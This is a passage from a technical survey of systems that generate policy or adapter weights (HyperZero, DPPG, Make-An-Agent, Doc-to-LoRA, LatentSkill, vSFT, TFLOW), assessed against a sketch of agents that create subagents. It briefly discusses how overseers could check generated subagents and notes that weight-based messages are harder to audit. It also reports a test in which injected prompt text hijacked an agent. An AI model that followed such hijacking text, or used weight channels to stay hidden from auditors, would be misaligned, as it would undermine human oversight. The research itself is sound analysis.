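A generated policy doesn't need to be frozen if the conditioning input stays the same throughout a task. Keynan, Sarafian and Kraus (2021), in *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks*, modified two existing meta-reinforcement learning methods so that a context identifying the task determines the policy's weights. The generated policy has one hidden layer of 256 units.

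In their version of the first method, MAML, the context is a label, such as "forward" or a target speed. MAML normally adapts a policy to each new task with a few steps of gradient descent. The hypernetwork version did not need these steps and scored about 50% higher than an ordinary policy that received the same label as an extra input.

Keynan and colleagues suggest that this is because an ordinary policy mixes the label with every observation, so the gradients for all tasks and situations mix in the same weights. With a hypernetwork, training can first average the gradient over all the situations in one task, then use the result to adjust how the label determines the weights. To check whether this made learning steadier, they took 50 separate training steps from the same point and measured how well each resulting policy performed. Performance varied much less with the hypernetwork.

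In their version of the second method, PEARL, an encoder infers the context from recorded experience of the task. This is closer to Kwiatkowski's sketch than using labels, because the agent has to find out what the task is. If the context stays constant during an episode, as in the original PEARL, the policy's weights do too. The hypernetwork version's final score was 15% higher than ordinary PEARL's, and it matched ordinary PEARL's final score in 70% fewer training steps.

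They also trained both versions to run at target speeds from 0 to 2.5 and tested them on speeds from 2.5 to 3. The hypernetwork version did slightly worse on the training speeds but better on the new ones, where a policy that had only learned to run at a familiar speed would have lost reward.

(In their 2022 paper, Beck and colleagues describe this system differently. They say that the recorded experience goes to the policy and not to the hypernetwork. Keynan and colleagues' own equation for the policy has the context determining the weights, and they report the reverse arrangement only for the critic, the network that predicts returns.)

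### From a task description to a policy

*Hypernetworks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Morissette and colleagues, 2023) introduced HyperZero, a system that removes exploration altogether. It takes in numbers that describe the task, such as the desired speed and the length of the robot's torso, and outputs a policy that should work immediately.

HyperZero was trained on recordings of other agents, ten episodes from each. Each of these agents had been trained on a separate task for a million steps with a standard algorithm, TD3. HyperZero's loss compares the generated policy's action with the agent's action in each recorded situation. HyperZero also generates a second network, which predicts future reward, and another part of the loss keeps that network's predictions consistent with the policy.

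The tests used a simulated cheetah, walker and finger. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues trained on a random 85% of the tasks, tested on the other 15%, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. They present the results as curves and say that, on many new tasks, HyperZero performs nearly as well as an agent trained on the task itself.

Their experiment also compares a hypernetwork with one ordinary policy that receives the goal as an extra input. They trained the ordinary policy on the same data with the same kinds of loss, and HyperZero clearly outperformed it. They suggest that HyperZero generalises from one policy to another, while the ordinary policy can generalise only from one action to another, but they did not test this explanation separately. The tests were also easier than they might seem, because the tasks were split at random and most test tasks probably fell between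 training tasks, for example a speed of 4 when the training set included slightly higher and lower speeds.

HyperZero generates complete policies that run on their own, but it does not explore. Other agents gather the experience, and a person describes each new task, which provides an explicit request to check the result against. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues suggest generating a policy for a proposed reward and watching how it behaves before training for a million steps. This preview could reveal a badly chosen reward if the generated policy resembles the one that training would produce.

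### Policy Network Diffusion

In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) returned to learning from checkpoints, using work they had done at the technology company Tencent in 2024. For each environment, they trained a policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, until it stopped improving. They then trained it for roughly as long again, saving 200 checkpoints.

The generator, DPPG, combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model that works on the autoencoder's codes. The autoencoder cuts each checkpoint's weights into patches before compressing them. The diffusion model is conditioned on an index number that identifies the environment.

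Liu and Ye generated 200 policies for each of 30 environments: 20 Atari video games, five classic control tasks and five MuJoCo tasks. In the main Atari tests, DPPG generated only the action layer, the last layer of the network, which converts the network's internal signals into a choice of action. This layer has between 1,539 and 9,234 weights, out of about 1.69 million. The layers that process the screen presumably came from the original agent, so these tests show much less than the generation of a whole policy. A separate test on the same 20 games did generate all 1.69 million weights. The table compares the average return of the generated policies with that of the original PPO policies:

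| Test | Generated policies higher | Equal | Generated policies lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate DPPG for each of 30 environments | 25 | 2 | 3 |
| One DPPG for all 30 environments | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Whole networks for 20 Atari games | 13 | 1 | 6 |

Liu and Ye write that the single DPPG beat the original policies in most tasks, but their figures show that it did worse in half. Some losses were large. In the game CrazyClimber, the average fell from 136,518 to 75,425, and in HalfCheetah, a running task, it fell from 5,079 to 1,949.

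The gains from separate generators are also hard to interpret. Many were smaller than the spread of returns, and some might come from the extra training behind the checkpoints rather than the generator. Liu and Ye did not test for memorisation, although their checkpoints, like p-diff's, came from consecutive stages of a single run. In one test, the autoencoder compressed more than a million weights into 32 numbers and rebuilt policies that did at least as well as the originals, which is easiest to explain if the checkpoints were nearly alike.

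Liu and Ye tested DPPG on eight Atari games that were not used in training. An index cannot identify an unseen game, so they replaced it with recordings of expert play. The generated policies played poorly before further training. In StarGunner, for instance, one scored 290, compared with 49,220 after further training. The weights DPPG generated initially scored lower than standard random starting weights in four of the eight games, but after further training, the policies that began with DPPG's weights scored highest in all eight. DPPG may therefore provide a good starting point for learning a new game, but it did not produce a subagent that could already play one. The results table gives one score per game and no measure of variation between runs.

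In their list of contributions, Liu and Ye claim to be the first to propose generating policy weights directly with diffusion models, but in the preface they claim only to be among the first to explore it systematically. The stronger claim is wrong, because G.pt, a diffusion model, generated Cartpole policies in 2022. Liu and Ye cite the G.pt paper but describe its method as a variational autoencoder, a different kind of generative model. They do not cite GoGePo, which generated whole policies without diffusion in 2022, or Make-An-Agent, a diffusion-based policy generator published in 2024. DPPG is more distinctive in using one model for 30 environments whose policies have different shapes and sizes, but this version did worse than the original policies in half of the tests.

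### How close each system comes

The table scores the systems on the three parts of Kwiatkowski's set-up. A policy counts as acting alone if its weights stay fixed while it runs. The last column gives the measurement closest to a test of alignment between the creator and the policy.

| System | Learn | Create | Act alone | Closest measurement to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoGePo, Faccio and colleagues | Yes, over many episodes | Yes | Yes | Requested return against achieved return |
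| Task embedding, Beck and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, within a few episodes | Yes | No, new weights at every step | Return or success rate only |
| Recurrent hypernetwork, Beck and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, within a few episodes | Yes | No, new weights at every step | Return or success rate only |
| MAML version, Keynan and colleagues | Partly, a label identifies the task | Yes | Yes | Return only |
| PEARL version, Keynan and colleagues | Yes, from recorded experience | Yes | Yes, if the context stays constant | Return at speeds outside the training range |
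| HyperZero, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues | No, other agents supply the data | Yes | Yes | Return on tasks left out of training |
| DPPG, Liu and Ye | No, other agents supply the checkpoints | Partly, only the action layer in the main Atari tests | Yes | Return only |

GoGePo and the PEARL version come closest to what Kwiatkowski described, but none of these papers set out to measure alignment between a creator and its creation. GoGePo's comparison of requested and achieved returns tests whether a policy collects the commanded amount of reward, but not how it earns that reward. The tests with new speeds are more informative because a policy that keeps pursuing an old target loses reward. However, a low return could mean that the policy was pursuing the wrong speed or pursuing the right one badly. Recording the speed at which each policy settled would help distinguish these cases.

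## What changes if the agent outputs a code for a policy instead of its weights?

Kwiatkowski's sketch lets the agent output a policy embedding, or code, in place of the weights. If s is an observation and z is a code, there are two ways to turn the code into behaviour, and a third design needs no code at all:

- f(s, z): an ordinary policy with one fixed set of weights reads the code as an extra input, next to each observation.
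- f(s; D(z)): a decoder, D, turns the code into weights. The policy runs with those weights and receives only observations.
- f(s; θ): the agent outputs every weight in θ itself.

A hypernetwork can serve as the decoder, so the last two designs may contain the same parts. They differ in what the agent controls. With a frozen decoder, the agent chooses only z, however much it learns later. (GoGePo's policy fingerprints are codes too, but they describe a finished policy and don't build one.)

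### A cart with a reversed motor

The cart shows what a decoder can do that an extra input cannot. Suppose some carts have their motors wired backwards, so a command of 2 metres moves the cart 2 metres back. The code z is 1 for a normal motor and −1 for a reversed one. The target is at the 3-metre mark, and the cart starts at position 1 or 5. The correct commands are:

| | Cart at 1 | Cart at 5 |
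|---|---|---|
| Normal motor, z = 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Reversed motor, z = −1 | −2 | 2 |

A one-layer policy that takes the code as an extra input calculates wx + uz + b, where x is the cart's position and z is the code. Changing z shifts every command by the same amount but doesn't change w, which determines how the command depends on x. A normal motor needs commands that fall as x rises, and a reversed motor needs commands that rise with x, so no single w works for both. The weights with the smallest squared error over these four cases are all zero, so the cart never moves.

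A decoder can set w = −z and b = 3z. The command is then z(3 − x), which is correct in all four cases because the code now multiplies the observation instead of being added to it.

This limit is strict only for a single layer. A network with enough nonlinear hidden units can approximate the product of z and x even when z is another input. For realistic policies, then, the important difference between the designs is how well they learn from limited training.

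### When a decoder learns better

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, gives part of the answer. It begins with a game that rewards agents for choosing different actions from one another. With 16 agents, separate networks earned an average reward of 0.64, while one shared network that read each agent's ID as an extra input earned 0.13. Oddly, the shared network did better when it received only the ID, without observations. When two agents see the same thing but should act differently, the training update for one tends to undo the update for the other. Measurements of the gradients showed this conflict.

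HyperMARL gives each agent a learned embedding, and a hypernetwork turns the embedding into that agent's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the embeddings and the hypernetwork together. In Dispersion, a task in which four agents need different roles, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while the shared network with IDs performed poorly. When Tessera and colleagues also fed the observations into the hypernetwork, performance dropped in both Dispersion and a task where 17 agents control one humanoid body. This supports their explanation that the code and the observations should enter separately. But each embedding belongs to an agent that took part in training, so these experiments test whether agents can learn known roles, not whether the hypernetwork can create a policy for a new task.

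Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *HyPoGen*, did test new requests. Their system takes in a description of the task, such as a target speed or the length of a robot's arm, and works on a compressed version of the policy's weights. It starts from a learned code z₀ and changes it eight times:

z_k = z_{k−1} + λ_k ψ_k

Small networks calculate the step size λ_k and the direction ψ_k from the task description and the current code. The formula has the same form as gradient descent, but the system has no data from the new task, so it has to predict the corrections. A decoder then turns the final code into weights. The whole system learns by imitating expert agents. On the simulated cheetah, its imitation error fell with every update, from 71.5 after the first to 1.6 after the eighth.

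The experiments put an ordinary policy that reads the description, a plain hypernetwork (HyperZero) and HyPoGen side by side. For the simulated cheetah, finger and walker, Ren and colleagues trained on only 20% of the task settings, a much harder test than the 85% in HyperZero's original experiments. For the robot arm, they trained on 30%. The table shows a selection of the results on the remaining settings, as rewards for the cheetah and walker and success rates for the arm. The experts were trained separately on each setting:

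| Task and what varies | Extra input | HyperZero | HyPoGen | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, speed | 433 | 696 | 819 | 870 |
| Walker, speed and torso length | 186 | 394 | 410 | 814 |
| Lifting a cube, cube size | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.9% | 94.1% |
| Lifting a cube, controller stiffness | 0% | 0% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Moving a cube, cube size | 69.8% | 25.9% | 72.9% | 69.9% |
| Moving a cube, controller damping | 39.3% | 0% | 41.3% | 73.7% |

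HyPoGen had the best result in 16 of the 17 comparisons, although it was often far below the expert. HyperZero beat the extra-input policy in all nine comparisons on the cheetah, finger and walker, but in none of the eight on the robot arm, where it usually did much worse. Ren and colleagues conclude from those nine comparisons that hypernetworks are a more powerful approach than extra inputs, but their robot-arm results show that this depends on the task and on how the hypernetwork is built. All the tests used new settings of a familiar task rather than a different task.

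### Goals given as pictures

A numerical description is convenient in a simulator, but a robot's user may find it easier to supply a picture of the desired result. *Hyper-GoalNet*, by Zhou, Yao and colleagues, adapts HyPoGen's repeated updates to goals given as images. An encoder compresses a camera image of the current scene and an image of the goal into two codes, which a hypernetwork turns into the weights of a policy. Training used 950 demonstrations per task.

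Two additional training objectives shape the image codes. One makes the next code predictable from the current code and action. The other penalises any step of a successful demonstration that moves the code further from the goal's code.

Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 52% of trials on five kinds of simulated manipulation, such as threading and operating a coffee machine. The best competing method, C-BeT, which takes the goal as an input to a fixed network, succeeded in 32%. On two longer tasks, the figures were 78% and 59%. The trials used new starting arrangements of the objects, not new tasks. On a real robot, Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and C-BeT in 21.

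An experiment on the coffee task suggests that the generated weights do not account for all of this. Without the extra objectives, Hyper-GoalNet's success rate fell from 77% to 31%, well below the 55% of ordinary C-BeT. When Zhou and colleagues added the same objectives to C-BeT, its success rate rose to 69%. When both methods had good codes, generating the weights therefore improved success on this task by about eight percentage points.

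Like the agents that Beck and colleagues built, Hyper-GoalNet generates new weights at every step, so its policy never acts alone.

### From a recording to a working policy

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Make-An-Agent*, came closer to Kwiatkowski's sketch by starting from recorded experience of the task and producing a policy whose weights then stay fixed. The system has three parts, which learn separately:

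1. An autoencoder compresses a policy of 22,664 weights into a code of 2,048 numbers.
2. Another model compresses a recording into 256 numbers. Half describe the first 60 steps and half describe the states just after the robot succeeds. Training teaches it to match the start of each recording with its own ending.
3. A diffusion model takes in those 256 numbers and turns random noise into a policy code, from which the decoder builds the weights.

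For training, Liang and colleagues collected 1,500 checkpoints for each of ten robot-arm tasks, saving them only once a policy's test success rate had reached 100%. They then tested the system on eight tasks outside the training set. Several closely resembled training tasks, such as closing a window instead of opening it. For each new task, they took 100 recordings from another agent's early training and generated one policy from each.

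Averaged over the eight new tasks, about 16% of these policies were fully successful, meaning they succeeded from every starting arrangement tested, compared with 37% on familiar tasks. The rate ranged from 4% for pressing a handle sideways to 55% for closing a drawer. The five best policies for each task did far better, with average success rates between 45% and 100%, but finding them requires running all hundred. A creator that generated one policy for a new task and released it untested would get a fully successful one about one time in six.

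The creator also needs useful experience first. The 256 numbers include the states after a success, so the recording apparently has to show some agent completing the task at least once, perhaps clumsily.

Liang and colleagues argue that their generator does more than memorise. On the new tasks, the weights of its policies mostly had a cosine similarity below 0.2 to those of the agents that supplied the recordings, where 1 would mean that the two lists of weights point in the same direction. This is weak evidence of novelty, because reordering hidden units can lower the similarity by itself, and because they compared the policies with the recorded agents rather than with the nearest training checkpoints. The tests that Zeng and colleagues ran on other generators would be more informative.

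### Could an overseer study every policy in advance?

A short code might make created subagents easier to check. This is an inference from how decoders work, and none of these four papers was designed to test it.

If a code has k numbers and the decoder is smooth and frozen, the policies it can build form a family with at most k dimensions. For example, if a cart's decoder always sets w = −1 and b = z, every policy it builds drives the cart to mark z and stops there. An overseer who limits z to values between 0 and 10 knows that no code will send the cart off a 10-metre track, whatever the agent's reasons for choosing it. An agent that output w and b directly could choose w = 1 and b = −3, which would double the cart's distance from the 3-metre mark at every step.

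An ordinary policy that takes a code as input is limited to a family of policies in the same way, but its code can still change during a run. With a decoder, nobody can misuse the code during the run, but an overseer can't use it to correct the policy either.

The number of policies to check grows very quickly with the length of the code. At 21 values per number, a two-number code gives 441 policies, which an overseer could run one by one. A ten-number code, the length of the task embedding that Beck and colleagues used in 2022, gives about 17 trillion. For Make-An-Agent's 2,048 numbers, the overseer could only test a sample. Shortening the code has a cost, because Liang and colleagues found that codes that were too small could prevent the decoder from restoring working policies. (Codes that were too large also hurt performance, so a shorter code is sometimes better for both purposes.)

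Even a complete study covers only the environments the overseer tried. For example, the policy with w = −1 and b = 3 goes straight to its target with a normal motor, but with a reversed motor it moves further away at every step. Fixing the decoder limits which policies can exist, but it doesn't limit how those policies behave in unfamiliar conditions.

### Similar codes and shared faults

An overseer who tests only a sample of policies has to assume that the untested ones behave like their tested neighbours. Even with a smooth decoder, where a small change in the code makes a small change in the weights, the effect on behaviour can be large after many steps. Suppose the decoder sets w = −z and b = 3z, and the motor is normal. Each step then multiplies the cart's distance from the 3-metre mark by 1 − z. After 20 steps, a cart that started 1 metre away is about 12 centimetres from the mark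 if z is 1.9, and about 6.7 metres from it if z is 2.1. GoGePo's commands caused similar jumps in two environments.

Distance between codes can also mislead in the other direction. When Tessera and colleagues gave four agents the same destination, the agents' embeddings moved only slightly closer together during training, from an average cosine distance of 1 (perpendicular) to 0.88. With different destinations, the distance stayed near 1. An overseer who looked only at the codes could easily have concluded that the four agents with the same destination had separate goals.

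Hyper-GoalNet offers a related test, although its codes represent images rather than policies. Zhou and colleagues counted a task as complete when the code for the current image was close enough to the code for the goal. On the coffee task, this matched the simulator's result in 86.6% of trials on average. In the hardest version, agreement fell to 76%, and the method counted 74% of trials as successes when the robot had succeeded in only 62%. A creator that used the distance between codes to decide whether its subagent had finished would sometimes accept unfinished work.

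A shared decoder also passes its faults to every policy it builds. If a cart's decoder sets b to z + 0.4 instead of z, every policy stops 40 centimetres past its mark unless the agent learns to choose codes that compensate. Liang and colleagues say the autoencoder limits what their generator can do, which is consistent with this, though they did not measure how often the same fault appeared across policies. Sharing a decoder makes a consistent fault easier to notice and lets engineers fix it once for all future policies. But subagents from one decoder are poor checks on each other, since a fault that makes one fail is likely to be in the rest.

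## Do language-model systems already create specialised agents by generating weights?

In a limited sense, language-model systems already create specialised agents by generating weights. Researchers have built generators that turn a document, a written procedure or feedback on a failed attempt into an adapter, and some of the adapted models then do household tasks or shop online in simulators. But the generators usually learn from examples of good behaviour rather than from reward. Policies from one decoder share its faults, and language-model adapters share far more because they all modify the same frozen model.

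### How text becomes an adapter

Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin, Tang and Lange, 2025) generates adapters from a description of a task. A text encoder turns the description into an embedding. A small hypernetwork combines this with embeddings for a layer and a type of weight matrix, then outputs the adapter for that matrix. The hypernetwork was trained on ordinary fine-tuning datasets to reduce the adapted model's errors in predicting each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer.

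*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) generates an adapter from a whole document. The frozen model first processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes in the activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. For each layer, eight learned queries each extract a weighted mixture of these activations. Each mixture becomes one row of A and one column of B, so each generated adapter has rank 8 regardless of the text's length. For very long documents, the system generates an adapter for each chunk and joins them, which raises the rank.

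The hypernetwork learns to imitate the frozen model's own answers when the document is in the prompt. If c is the document, x a question and y an answer, the loss is

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ+H(c)(y | x) )

The first distribution comes from the frozen model given the document and the question, and the second comes from the adapted model given only the question. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they match.

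Suppose the document says that a cart's motor is wired backwards, and the question is which way the cart will go if told to move forward. Given the document, the frozen model gives "back" a probability of 0.9 and "forward" 0.1. If the adapted model gives each answer 0.5, the loss is about 0.37. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.04.

Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts to adapt a frozen model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model reached about 82% of the frozen model's score, though only the frozen model had the passage in its prompt. Adapters fitted to each passage by gradient descent, using 20 generated questions, reached 69% and took over 100 seconds per passage, while the hypernetwork took less than one second. On three tests with longer documents, the hypernetwork's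 adapters reached between 48% and 86% of the score with the text in the prompt.

A simpler version learned to store a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It was trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it remained almost perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the frozen model could take in at once.

### Unrequested changes

Storing a text in the weights also affected answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues generated an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked SQuAD questions without the passages. The adapted model scored 0.096, while the frozen model scored 0.201 with the same sentence in its prompt. An adapter made by gradient descent caused no such drop. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the stored text, because all its training questions were.

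Charakorn and colleagues also tried putting the question in the adapter and leaving the passage in the prompt. This is closer to creating an agent, because the adapter has to carry a task instead of facts. On average, the model's output contained 59% of the correct answer's wording, but only 4% of the output matched that answer. Simply repeating the passage could produce similar scores, so they are weak evidence that the adapter conveyed the question. In the examples they print, however, the model does address the question missing from its prompt.

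### A much larger target

Devine, Ryan and colleagues at the company Interval adapted this design to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters (*Internalizer*, 2026). They say the targets of earlier systems of this kind were all less than a tenth as large.

Training a hypernetwork against such a model takes a lot of compute, so about 90% of the hypernetwork is a trunk that works with any language model. Only the thin input and output layers are specific to one model. The trunk was first trained on five models with one to three billion parameters each. Moving it to DeepSeek V4 Flash then took about three days on 64 high-end processors. In a smaller test with 64-token documents, hypernetworks that started from the trained trunk passed 90% accuracy, while one trained from scratch stayed below 75% over the same number of steps.

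The training task was to reproduce a document from its adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document." The loss was the usual next-token prediction error, with an extra penalty for tokens the adapted model got wrong. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the frozen model.

The test behind these figures supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so one mistake cannot lead to others, as it could if the model wrote the document unaided. The method also failed on texts longer than those used in training. At 8,192 tokens, the adapter's advantage had almost disappeared, and at 16,384, the adapted model got 22–25% of tokens right, compared with 59–68% for the frozen model. The experiment shows that a generator can store text in a very large model, but Devine and colleagues did not test the adapters on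 questions or tasks, so it does not show that a generator can produce a specialised agent.

### Turning written skills into adapters

Many language-model agents use skills, which are written procedures such as a checklist for releasing software. The relevant skill normally goes in the prompt, where it takes up space at every step. Two groups instead converted skills into adapters and tested them in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks such as cleaning a tomato and putting it in the microwave.

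Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSkill*, first trained a hypernetwork on about 171,000 skill documents. It learned to turn each document into an adapter that helped the frozen model, Qwen3-8B, reproduce or complete the text. They then trained the hypernetwork on 237 runs of household tasks and 500 runs of question answering by o3, an OpenAI model. For each run, it generated one adapter from the skill, and the loss measured how well the adapted model predicted o3's output at every step.

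The agent succeeded in 74.3% of household tasks on ALFWorld's in-distribution tests and 69.4% on its out-of-distribution tests. With the same skills in the prompt instead, it succeeded in 52.9% and 56.0%. The adapters also cut the number of prompt tokens by about 64%. On questions that required searching for information, the improvement was smaller, from 32.6% to 35.6%. Text-to-LoRA, trained on the same runs, did worse than the written skills on all three measures.

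Yu and colleagues also multiplied adapters by a number to vary their strength. On the in-distribution tests, success was 43.6% at strength 0 (the frozen model alone), 74.3% at 0.6 and 22.9% at 1.2. On the out-of-distribution tests, success at strength 1.2 was 8.2%. The main in-distribution result equals the best score in this experiment, so they may have chosen the strength using the same tasks on which they report results.

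In another test, the prompt included text meant to hijack the agent. In-distribution success fell to 8.6% with the written skill and to 38.6% with the adapter. Moving the skill into the weights helped, but the attack still cut the adapted agent's success almost in half.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, used a similar procedure with about 101,000 skills for training. They added demonstrations of how to apply the skills, then longer runs in OpenCode, a program that lets a language model edit files and use tools. Besides ALFWorld, they used SkillEval, a set of 100 practical tasks, each of which calls for between one and three skills. The ordinary adapters in the table came from gradient descent on recorded runs. The ALFWorld figures are success rates and the SkillEval figures are scores out of 100:

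| Test and model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Ordinary adapter | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 57.3 | 63.5 | 94.5 | 95.3 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

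On ALFWorld, the generated adapters did far better than written skills, but a single ordinary adapter for each model came within eight points of the generated ones. On SkillEval, the ordinary adapter did better than the generated ones for two of the three models. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on suitable behaviour, whether or not a generator produces the weights.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for generation. An ordinary adapter trained on the same runs completed only 45.0% and 47.8% of household tasks. Generation may help most when demonstrations are few, since Yu and colleagues had 237 household runs, while the ordinary adapter in Zhao and colleagues' ALFWorld tests learned from 41,686 individual steps. But the two set-ups also differ in other ways, and their scores are not directly comparable, since even the results for Qwen3-8B with a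 written skill are about 20 points apart.

In both ALFWorld tests, the agent was given the right skill, so neither tested whether it could work out which specialist it needed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used five adapters for all 274 household tasks and chose one for each task using the task type recorded in the game's files.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to this with a loop that writes a skill for a new task and generates an adapter from the skill. The loop then checks the agent's solution and rewrites the skill if the check fails. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on SkillEval's single-skill tasks from 46.9 to 53.2, though the extra attempts may explain part of the gain. The score reached 56.5 when they also kept a running average of the adapters from accepted solutions and added a little of it to each new adapter.

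### Feedback that changes the weights

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vSFT*, built a loop in which an agent's experience of a task determines its next adapter:

1. A hypernetwork turns the agent's general instructions, worked examples and any earlier feedback into an adapter.
2. The adapted agent attempts the task. Its prompt contains only the task and what has happened so far in this attempt.
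3. If the attempt fails, a supervisor model examines the record, explains what went wrong and writes down a reusable skill.
4. The hypernetwork uses the new feedback to generate another adapter, which replaces the old one.

The loop stops when the agent succeeds or after ten attempts. In the basic version, one model, Qwen3-4B, acts as both agent and supervisor.

Wen and colleagues started with the hypernetwork from Doc-to-LoRA, which produced agents with success rates near zero. Being able to store documents evidently did not make it able to steer an agent. They then trained it on successful runs by agents that had the instructions and feedback in their prompts. If c is this material, q is the task and history so far, and a is the action that the successful agent took, the loss is the average of

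−log π_θ+H(c)(a | q)

which falls as the adapted agent, π, gives the recorded action a higher probability.

They tested the system in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find products that meet a customer's requirements. Reflexion, the closest alternative, keeps the feedback in the prompt. GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement learning methods that train the agent's weights before the test. The table gives success rates, with the two ALFWorld test sets averaged:

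| Method, using Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training or feedback | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| Reflexion, up to ten attempts | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT, first attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

vSFT's first-attempt scores are well below those of the reinforcement learning methods, so its strong results depend on retries. But Wen and colleagues report that it beat reinforcement learning when both had the same number of attempts. The comparison with Reflexion is the clearest evidence that changing the weights helps, because both methods allow ten attempts. vSFT also solved more of the tasks that both methods failed on the first attempt.

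Of the language-model systems here, vSFT fits Kwiatkowski's sketch best. The agent gains experience, a generator produces weights from that experience, and the new version acts with those weights fixed for a whole attempt. However, the system revises the same agent for the same task rather than creating a separate helper for part of a larger job.

### Messages between agents as weight changes

In most multi-agent language-model systems, one agent writes a message and the software adds it to another agent's prompt. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced TFLOW (Thought Flow) in *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice*. It replaces the message with a temporary change to the receiving agent's weights.

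TFLOW has three agents, all running on the same frozen Qwen3-4B model with different instructions. Two of them, the senders, each process the question once without writing anything. The first is instructed to plan the reasoning, and the second to supply relevant knowledge and constraints that the question doesn't state. For each sender, the generator takes in a weighted average of the hidden states (activations) from the sender's layers and produces a rank-4 adapter covering 252 weight matrices in the third agent, the receiver. The receiver then answers the question.

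For each of those matrices, TFLOW fuses the senders' adapters as follows:

ΔW = (α/r) Σᵢ gᵢ BᵢAᵢ

Here BᵢAᵢ is the change from sender i, r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. A small gating network scores each sender's hidden states, and a softmax function converts the scores into positive shares, gᵢ, that add up to 1. Bao and colleagues set α to 8 and r to 4, so α/r is 2. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3, then ΔW = 1.4B₁A₁ + 0.6B₂A₂. The gate can shift influence from one sender to the other, but only the generator can reduce the influence of both at once, by producing adapters with smaller weights.

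The generator learned from 32,000 examples of reasoning and coding. The main loss was the receiver's error in predicting the example answers. A second loss penalised the generator for producing similar adapters for consecutive questions:

L = L_task + λ cos²(v, v_previous)

The vectors v and v_previous list the adapter weights for the current and previous questions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages failures like that of the cart hypernetwork that ignored the requested target, but different weights don't guarantee usefully different behaviour.

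Bao and colleagues compared TFLOW with the receiver working alone and with a version in which the first two agents write messages. The table shows accuracy on five tests, and the last column shows how many fewer tokens TFLOW processed than the version with messages:

| Test | One agent | TFLOW | Written messages | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 59.0% | 67.0% | 71.5% | 79% |
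| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.0% | 92.1% | 93.8% | 83% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 16.2% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 73% |
| MBPP+, programming | 59.8% | 67.2% | 68.5% | 76% |
| HumanEval+, programming | 56.7% | 65.2% | 75.0% | 72% |

TFLOW beat the single agent on all five tests, by as much as 8.5 percentage points, and processed 5–33% fewer tokens. Agents that exchanged written messages were more accurate on every test, but took 2.3 to 4.6 times as long. TFLOW was slower than the single agent on four tests, because each question needs its own adapter, which makes it harder to process questions in batches.

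The largest gap between TFLOW and written messages was 9.8 points, on HumanEval+. Bao and colleagues suggest that messages help with programming partly because writing them gives the system more room to plan and correct its work. They didn't test this separately, for example by letting TFLOW's receiver write longer answers.

Some of TFLOW's gain does not come from communication. Bao and colleagues also trained one fixed adapter on the same data and used it for every question, and it too beat the single agent. On average, TFLOW beat the single agent by 7.6 points and the fixed adapter by 4.3, so ordinary training seems to account for about 3.3 points of the gain.

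On GSM8K, giving the receiver an adapter from a different kind of task helped a little, one from another GSM8K question helped more, and the correct one helped most. The adapters therefore seem to contain some information about the particular question, as well as some that is useful more generally. How much they vary between problems depends on the test. Adapters for different MBPP+ problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, while those for another set of mathematics problems averaged 0.93.

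Unlike skills and supervisor feedback, a TFLOW adapter never appears as text. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it harder to audit the system or trace unexpected behaviour to a sender.

### How far this is from Kwiatkowski's set-up

As with any adapter, most of what the agent can do comes from the frozen model. In LatentSkill's household tests, the frozen model solved 43.6% of the in-distribution tasks without an adapter. If an adapted agent misbehaves, engineers can remove the adapter and see whether the behaviour remains. They can't do this with a policy generated from scratch. But a well-behaved frozen model does not guarantee a well-behaved agent, because a generated adapter can severely damage the frozen model's abilities. This happened in LatentSkill when the adapter was applied too strongly, and in the Internalizer tests when the documents were too long.

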